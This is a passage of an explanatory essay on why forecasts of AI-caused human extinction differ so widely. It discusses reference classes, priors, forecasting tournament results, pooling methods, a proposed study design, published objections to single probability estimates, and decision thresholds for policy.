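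A default can also enter through the way people set up an argument. A concerned participant, alias Teshi, observed that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent steps with a 50% chance each, the first gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. Choosing which outcome to break into steps therefore implicitly sets a default.

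However, Wesley (an alias), one of the concerned participants who doubted that base rates help much with AI, told a sceptic that reference classes mattered less in this forecast than they usually do. For people like Wesley, the comparison with species may illustrate a conclusion they had already reached on other grounds. The study did not ask participants for a prior separately from a final estimate, so it cannot show how common this was.

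### Outcomes and dates

The gap between the groups depends heavily on the question:

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned participants | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Any of a broader set of bad outcomes, by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| Any of the same set, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

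On a logarithmic scale, moving from existential catastrophe to the broader set removes about 65% of the gap, and extending the period to 1,000 years removes another 27%. A later version of the research, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, had a similar result. The differences shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond, according to the abstract on Philip Eyrikson Tetlock's Wharton School faculty page.

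These percentages make the groups seem to agree more than they do, because the broader set includes harms from people misusing AI, and the groups have similar views on some of those. For example, the sceptics gave a 4% chance that misuse would cause a large drop in human well-being by 2100, and the concerned group gave 2%. Including such outcomes brings the totals closer together without resolving any disagreement about extinction.

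The groups differ much more about AI that acts on its own goals than about AI used as a weapon. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.03% and 0.5%, a factor of 17 in odds. For AI causing it intentionally, they were 0.02% and 12%, a factor of about 680. The second gap could be larger because the concerned group started from the record of capable newcomers, or because it found the arguments about AI's goals convincing.

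Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. Sceptics argued that people would still be needed for a long tail of important tasks, that robotics would lag behind, and that society might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems.

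For the sceptics, timing is hard to separate from the default as a cause of the spread, because "the world usually changes slowly" is itself a prior about timing. Someone who starts from it will expect the same dangers as everyone else but place them in later centuries, which is roughly what the sceptics did.

The choice of summary statistic can also create an apparent disagreement. The 16.2% that a reader compared with the tournament's results comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that this was the mean answer and that the median was 5%. The tournament's AI experts had a median of 3% for extinction, a narrower outcome than the survey's. Most of the difference between 3% and 16.2% therefore comes from comparing a median with a mean.

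### Trust in long arguments

The two groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. In the accounting above, this counts as a difference in the likelihood ratio, because the same argument might multiply one person's odds by seven and leave another's unchanged.

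A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the difference might be a side effect of the defaults, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a long argument for why it will happen, while someone who expects no break can point to the record. Another reader wondered whether the concerned group trusts such arguments in general or only when they are about AI, which would look more like special pleading. The researchers would like to find out by running similar studies on other topics.

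A third reader thought that if an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign the argument is weak. It is some evidence, but it would be stronger if those people had earned their records on long-run questions.

Some of the spread may come from confirmation bias rather than from priors or evidence. In their paper on the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions so distant that nobody could soon prove them wrong. They point out that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. Sceptics face the same temptation, because their forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon either.

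### The expected pace of AI

The best evidence on pace comes from the panel of AI experts that gave forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed the panel from May 19 to June 10 on the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years. Members gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

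| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid instead of slow progress multiplies the odds for 2100 by about 5.4. The same people answered both questions, so the difference comes from the assumed pace. If the sceptics in the 2023 study had been certain of slow progress and the concerned group certain of rapid progress, this factor would explain about a third of the gap between them on a logarithmic scale. The actual share is probably smaller, because few people were certain of either. The panel also forecast an outcome less extreme than extinction, and pace might matter more or less for extinction.

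Experts who disagreed about the total still agreed that pace matters because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before that happened.

Superforecasters also give higher probabilities than experts when the threshold for harm is lower. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert gave 62%. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year, Robins reports a superforecaster median of 0.88%, below the experts' figure in either scenario. Superforecasters therefore think a serious AI disaster is likely, but they seem to think that very few become global catastrophes. This could reflect a default based on past disasters or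 a judgement about how governments will respond.

### Different answers to the same premises

Estimates remain spread out even when everyone uses the same argument. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report assigned their own probabilities to its six premises. One of them, the philosopher David Thorstad, arrived at 0.00002% for existential catastrophe by 2070, which is 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's 5%.

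Moderate differences at each step are enough to produce a gap this large. Someone who thought each of the six premises was one eighth as likely as Carlsmith did would get about the same overall probability as Thorstad. For example, Carlsmith gave 65% to the first premise and 40% to the third, so this person would give about 8% and 5%.

This comparison holds the premises fixed but not the prior. A reviewer who finds the conclusion incredible may lower the probability of every premise until the product looks right, in which case the estimate comes from the default. Another may doubt each premise on its merits and arrive at the same number. Only the first would change the premise probabilities after switching to a different reference class.

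### A forecaster who changed the weights

Robins is a clearer case because he published his calculation twice. He put the chance of AI doom at 3.38% in 2025 and raised it to 17.42% in August 2026. Both times he started with an inside view, built from his probabilities for claims such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "superalignment is a tractable problem", and then adjusted the result for outside considerations.

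His inside view rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. In 2025 the outside considerations had divided his odds by about 17. If he had applied the same adjustment in 2026, his estimate would have been about 4.1%. The new evidence about AI therefore accounts for less than one percentage point of the 14-point rise in his estimate, or about 11% of the change on a logarithmic scale.

The rest came from changes to the outside considerations, one of which was a reference class. Robins had counted the long record of false predictions that the world was about to end. He now thinks this is the wrong class, because religious zealots and cranks made most of those predictions. He prefers the class of cases in which leading experts said that innovations in their own field might cause human extinction. Besides AI, the only case he can find is nuclear weapons. He also accepts the disputed claim that, because of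 selection effects, humanity's survival so far is no evidence of safety.

He also stopped counting the apparent calm of AI developers and officials as reassurance, and cut the weight he gives to superforecasters from 80% to 60%. His new estimate is a linear pool of their 0.88% and his own 42.2%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.2% = 17.4%

Robins's inside view supplies 97% of the total, an example of tail dominance. He says he could have adjusted logarithmically instead. With the same weights, the logarithmic pool is 4.9%, and this choice of formula affects his estimate much more than everything he learned about AI in a year.

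His case shows that someone can change his estimate a lot by changing reference classes and weights, while his view of the evidence stays almost the same. It does not show how much is due to the default alone, because he changed several things at once and the superforecasters' median reflects both their priors and their reading of the evidence. He is also only one blogger, and most people who publish an estimate do not show how they reached it.

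### A study that would isolate the prior

None of these results isolates the effect of the prior. The expert panel isolates the effect of the assumed pace of AI, and the conditional forecasts in the 2023 study isolate how people would react to certain future events. Robins separates his inside view from the rest of his estimate, but the rest includes more than a reference class.

Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a public talk in March 2026, asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gave the talk. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, though about 61% did not change their answer. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate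 and nobody lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs.

The survey recorded each person's starting and final estimates, which few studies do. But most of the audience had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments, so the starting estimates were not priors in the strict sense. The survey had no control group, and people who had just listened to a persuasive speaker may have felt pressure to agree. The paper also reports "likelihood ratios" as high as 3,734 to 1. These compare hypotheses about whether opinions in the room shifted, and have no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

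A better study would randomly assign the default:

1. Fix one outcome and period for everyone, such as human extinction within fifty years of the arrival of superhuman AI.
2. Randomly give each participant the record of one reference class (species, inventions or known threats), and ask for a prior. A fourth group would get no record.
3. Give everyone the same evidence about AI. For each item, ask how probable it would be if a catastrophe were coming and how probable if not.
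4. Ask for a final estimate, and compare it with the one that the prior and the likelihood ratios imply.

Because participants would be randomly assigned a record, any average difference between the groups' final estimates would come from the record. The likelihood ratios would show whether participants also read the evidence differently. If their final estimates were often far from those their own numbers implied, that would suggest that they were not combining a prior with evidence.

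Answers to the same questions would also show how much of the gap between sceptics and concerned people comes from the default. Suppose the median sceptic reported a prior of 0.1% and a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the median concerned participant reported 5% and 4.75. Their final estimates would be 0.12% and 20%, as in the 2023 study. The priors would differ by a factor of about 53 in odds and the likelihood ratios by a factor of about 4, so the default would account for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

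The study would also need another group that sees an irrelevant rate, such as the share of restaurants that close within a year, because people's estimates tend to drift towards any number they have just seen. Half of the participants should get the evidence before the reference class, since the order would make no difference to a consistent Bayesian. The items of evidence will overlap, so participants should also judge them as a whole.

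It would have to be much larger than the 2023 study. If final odds within a group had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between two groups would require about 175 people per group. Sixteen per group would be enough to detect only a tenfold difference.

Random assignment would work best on people who have not yet formed a view. Someone who has worked on AI safety for ten years will not adopt a new default after reading two pages about mammoths or asteroids, and cannot forget what they know about AI to report the prior they would have held without it. To learn how experts came to disagree, researchers would have to record students' priors before they enter the field and ask them again years later.

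## Objections to stating a single prior

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on any probability of AI catastrophe, whichever default it starts from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

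Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is ever clearly the right one, and that AI differs from other cases only in degree. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses, which is good enough for setting premiums. It is harder to choose a class for a country's exit from the eurozone, which could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent, and that the record of extinct animals is no evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

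A good theory can make up for missing cases. Physics, for example, lets astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. The risk from AI depends on technology and governance, and no comparable theory exists for either.

The remaining option is to rely on judgement, but forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that checking forecasters' track records would not identify those who overestimate rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier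 score.

These figures make the problem look harder than it is, because most of the imagined questions are about ordinary events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that are really one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. A few hundred questions about unlikely events could therefore expose the error. The other objection, that skill at forecasting other events may not carry over to AI, is harder to answer.

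Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That burden of proof is a principle about legitimate government, and someone could accept it while thinking the risk is high. They do not object to companies or academics using the forecasts.

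### What imperfect classes can rule out

According to Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give catastrophe a 50% chance. Most people reject that figure because they know most technologies do not destroy the world. They also know AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so they cannot treat it as a typical technology.

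Imperfect reference classes can also set upper limits on risk. Freitas-Groff calculated the highest extinction risk each threatening invention could have carried while still leaving a 1% chance that none of them caused extinction. That risk is about 5.5% per invention if all 81 count separately, and 48.7% with his smallest count. These limits apply to AI only if it resembles past inventions, and they ignore the selection effect that arises because only survivors can examine the record.

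A forecaster who doubts every class can still set limits on the prior. Suppose they give each of the three classes in the running example 20% of the weight. They keep the other 40% for the possibility that none of the classes fits, in which case the risk could be anything from 0 to 100%. The three classes contribute 2.1 percentage points, so the prior must be between 2.1% and 42.1%. With 5% on each class, the limits widen to 0.5% and 85.5%.

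A critic can avoid limits altogether only by giving the classes no weight, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor do. That seems too strong for the running example, which assumes that superhuman AI has already arrived. We then don't need the classes to estimate whether people will build it, and what earlier newcomers and inventions did after they arrived seems at least slightly relevant.

### The number implied by a decision

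Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor have implicit estimates of their own. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. These are fair questions, though Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus and so has an interest in the answer.

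Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number when they discuss a US official who considered a 15% risk optimistic. They say 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which implies a figure of around 0.015%. They also seem to prefer one reference class. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes them as comparing AI to electricity and quotes their objection to treating AI like a separate species.

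A decision can imply a number even if nobody states one. Suppose a policy would halve the risk of human extinction, but its drawbacks would be as bad as adding 2 percentage points to that risk. The policy is worth adopting only if the current risk is above 4%. An official who accepts this description and rejects the policy on balance is acting as if the risk were no higher than that.

The official can reject the policy without having a low estimate of the risk, if they think the policy would not work or that a government would not be justified in imposing it without better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor make both kinds of argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say they have not tried to quantify probabilities, and they recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. They also warn that drastic measures would make things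 much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But how much weight a government should give this warning depends on how likely AI is to be a normal technology.

"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" (2024) calls for policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether they should also do some good if the risk is high. A policy that passes both tests is easy to support without an estimate, but the most disputed proposals, such as halting AI development, are unlikely to pass both.

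### Objections to the outside view

Some people who are much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust reference classes. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, complains that people use the phrase "outside view" to end an argument. He accepts that this is sometimes justified, as in a study where Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they usually did. They would have predicted better by asking only when they had finished last time. Yudkowsky compares their situation to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many earlier draws.

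The economist Robin Hanson looked at four past jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He estimated from them that the economy would double every week or two after the next jump, and he warned readers to be wary of reasons why this case might be different. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison fails for AI that can improve itself. He replies that evidence that past cases help predict when students will finish their essays is no reason to stop looking for arguments about AI, when there are only four past jumps and they differ so much.

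Yudkowsky also objects to "reference-class tennis". For example, one blogger classed self-improving AI with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true, while Hanson classed it with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky says that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design. But whatever happens, people can say afterwards that AI belonged to whichever class fits the outcome. He prefers to reason about causes, even if the resulting predictions are weak and vague.

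Hanson objected that he had not tried to end the discussion and had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He suggested comparing how reliable each side's concepts had been. Freitas-Groff agrees with Yudkowsky that a reference class should begin the conversation, and suggests then asking how much each further argument should change the odds. That suggestion is a good answer to the complaint that reference classes end discussion.

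In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) objects to the term “outside view”. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worries that the other methods get credit from experiments that tested only reference classes.

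When sceptics assume that the world usually changes slowly, they could be relying on a base rate, an extrapolated trend or a distrust of strange claims. It helps to know which one a forecaster means, because the evidence for each is different. Kokotajlo wants people to stop using the term "outside view" and name the method instead. A later reviewer thought it would be enough to ask people what they meant by the term. Kokotajlo called that suggestion sensible but stood by his own, although asking seems to solve most of the problem.

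Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, recommends consulting several reference classes instead of looking for the right one. One of his examples is how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. Men in North Korea live to 68 on average, while Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Kim is the only member of the class of dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme. Manheim, a superforecaster, concludes that people need some model of the world before they can tell which cases are comparable.

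Several readers wanted to know how to weight the classes, and one offered $100 for a solution. Manheim thought weights were better than nothing but that understanding causes would help more. He says that when he forecast asset prices using the probabilities implied by options, he easily beat superforecasters who built models from past prices. No market gives a comparable probability of human extinction, and people disagree about what would cause it. A forecaster who follows his advice on AI may therefore end up with several default estimates and no agreed way to combine them.

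### Sets of priors

A forecaster can keep one prior for each reference class, instead of combining them, and update each separately. If the evidence about AI has a likelihood ratio of 10, the probabilities based on species, inventions and known threats rise to 41.8%, 29.1% and 0.054%, and remain far apart.

The set may not be enough to settle a decision. Take the policy that halves the risk at a cost equivalent to 2 percentage points of risk:

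| Default | Loss without the policy | Loss with the policy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 6.69 | 5.35 | Adopt |
| Threatening inventions | 3.94 | 3.97 | Reject |
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054 | 2.0027 | Reject |

The losses are measured in percentage points of extinction risk and include the policy's cost. Someone who acts only when all three priors in the set agree cannot choose between the two options, because neither is better under every prior.

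Other rules do give an answer, but they disagree. A cautious forecaster could compare the worst-case losses, 5.35 with the policy and 6.69 without it, and adopt the policy. Another could minimise the largest regret, meaning the extra loss from making the wrong choice. Adopting the policy could be worse than rejecting it by up to 2.00 points, and rejecting it could be worse by up to 1.35, so this forecaster would reject it. The linear pool also favours rejection, because 3.55% is below the 4% threshold. A forecaster who uses a set of priors avoids choosing weights but then has to choose a decision rule, which can be just as controversial.

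### Belief and plausibility

A probability of 25% could come from someone who has strong evidence on both sides or from someone who has almost none. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to tell them apart. Lohn works at CSET, the Georgetown centre that used the example of a die with some unseen sides. He divides a person's view into three parts that add up to 1:

- C is the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen.
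- N is the strength of the evidence that it will not.
- I is ignorance, the part that the evidence does not settle.

*Belief* in a catastrophe is C, and its *plausibility* is 1 − N, the share that the evidence against it has not ruled out. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

He applies this to the 2023 study, in which the sceptics began at 0.1% and the concerned participants at 25%. Nobody asked them how strong they thought the evidence was on each side, so he makes up values that fit those estimates:

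| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophe (belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Evidence against | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |

In this example, both groups give the evidence for catastrophe the same very low weight. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 because the sceptics have much more evidence against it. They could make progress by discussing that evidence, and further arguments for catastrophe might be irrelevant. Lohn thinks the real groups probably differed in their evidence both for and against catastrophe, since each had its own precedent.

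Turning these values back into a probability requires another assumption about how to divide the ignorance between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which amounts to choosing a prior. Lohn's formula in effect divides it in the same proportions as the evidence. Dividing it equally would give the sceptics about 25% and the concerned participants about 50%.

Combining people's views is also difficult. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are otherwise ignorant, their combined belief is 32%, because both have evidence for catastrophe and neither has evidence against it. If the rest of their evidence is against catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on how the combination rule handles conflicting evidence. If the experts have read the same articles, they are not independent and none of these figures is appropriate. Lohn suggests a form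 of logarithmic pooling for that case.

He acknowledges that having several rules that give different results is an important shortcoming, and he does not expect experts to judge the strength of evidence better than they judge probabilities. His practical advice is easier to accept: policymakers should keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

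Belief and plausibility can leave a decision as open as a set of priors does. For the concerned participants in the table, the policy's 4% threshold falls between a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.85%. Lohn notes that high plausibility could motivate more aggressive policy, but it may only mean that nobody has much evidence.

### Reporting the threshold

A forecaster can also publish the prior under each default and state how much weight the most pessimistic prior would need to change a particular decision. For the running example, the report would state the event and the period, then give the three priors separately.

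With a linear pool, the weight w at which the prior reaches a threshold t is:

w = (t − m)/(h − m)

Here h is the highest rate and m is the average rate of the other classes, using whatever weights the forecaster gives them. If inventions and known threats share the remaining weight equally, m is 1.97%, and the policy with the 4% threshold is worth adopting once species get more than 43% of the weight. Species get 33% when all three classes are weighted equally, so a fairly small change in the weights would reverse the decision.

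The answer depends heavily on how the forecaster divides the rest of the weight:

| Threshold for acting | Rest on known threats | Rest split equally | Rest on inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | Any weight | Any weight |
| 4% | 59.8% | 43.0% | 2.2% |
| 10% | Never | Never | Never |

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic policy implications, and that a 10% risk over a few decades would make AI a top priority. At the 1% threshold, someone who gives inventions and known threats equal weight should act even if they reject the species comparison entirely. At 10%, the priors alone can never justify acting, so the case for action would have to come from evidence specific to AI. Two people who disagree about the species comparison can therefore agree about whether to act.

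The report also has to name the pooling rule. If the other classes split the remaining weight equally, the species class would need 86% of the weight to bring the combined prior to 4% with a logarithmic pool, twice as much as with a linear pool.

Thresholds can also concern different events. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* recommends urgent investigation and precautions if there is a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology they can't be confident humanity would survive. This condition is much easier to meet than a 1% chance of extinction.

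### When a single number is still necessary

Some decisions don't require a single number. If two measures cost the same, and one halves the risk while the other reduces it by a tenth, the first is better at any level of risk. A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* makes this point about an official who wants to halve the risk and doesn't need a figure such as 27.45%. A single number is also unnecessary when every default is on the same side of the threshold for acting. For example, halving the risk at a cost equivalent to a one in a million chance of extinction would be worthwhile under all three defaults.

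When the defaults fall on both sides of the threshold, someone comparing costs and benefits has to choose a number or use another decision rule. A government dividing a budget between AI, pandemics and other dangers also needs some estimate of the size of each risk.

A range can lead to inconsistent choices if different people use different parts of it. Suppose one department relies on the species rate and spends $500 million to remove 1% of the risk, while another relies on the known-threats rate and rejects a $100 million programme that would remove 2%. The government has then paid five times the price of the rejected programme for half the risk reduction, and no single prior could justify both decisions.

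Ranges also make it harder to see when a forecast has changed or gone wrong. Hickman's example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the weeks before it, one headline said Russia probably would not attack and another said it would not, while President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. A range of 10% to 90% would have covered all three figures, so readers would not have seen the risk rising.

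People can also check whether precise numbers are consistent. In another of Hickman's examples, a sceptic puts the risk of AI catastrophe at about one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a severe AI-enabled cyberattack, which the sceptic gives a 1% chance. These figures conflict, because a 1% chance of a one in a thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's overall estimate. If the sceptic had called the risk "very low" and the attack "unlikely", nobody could have noticed the mistake.
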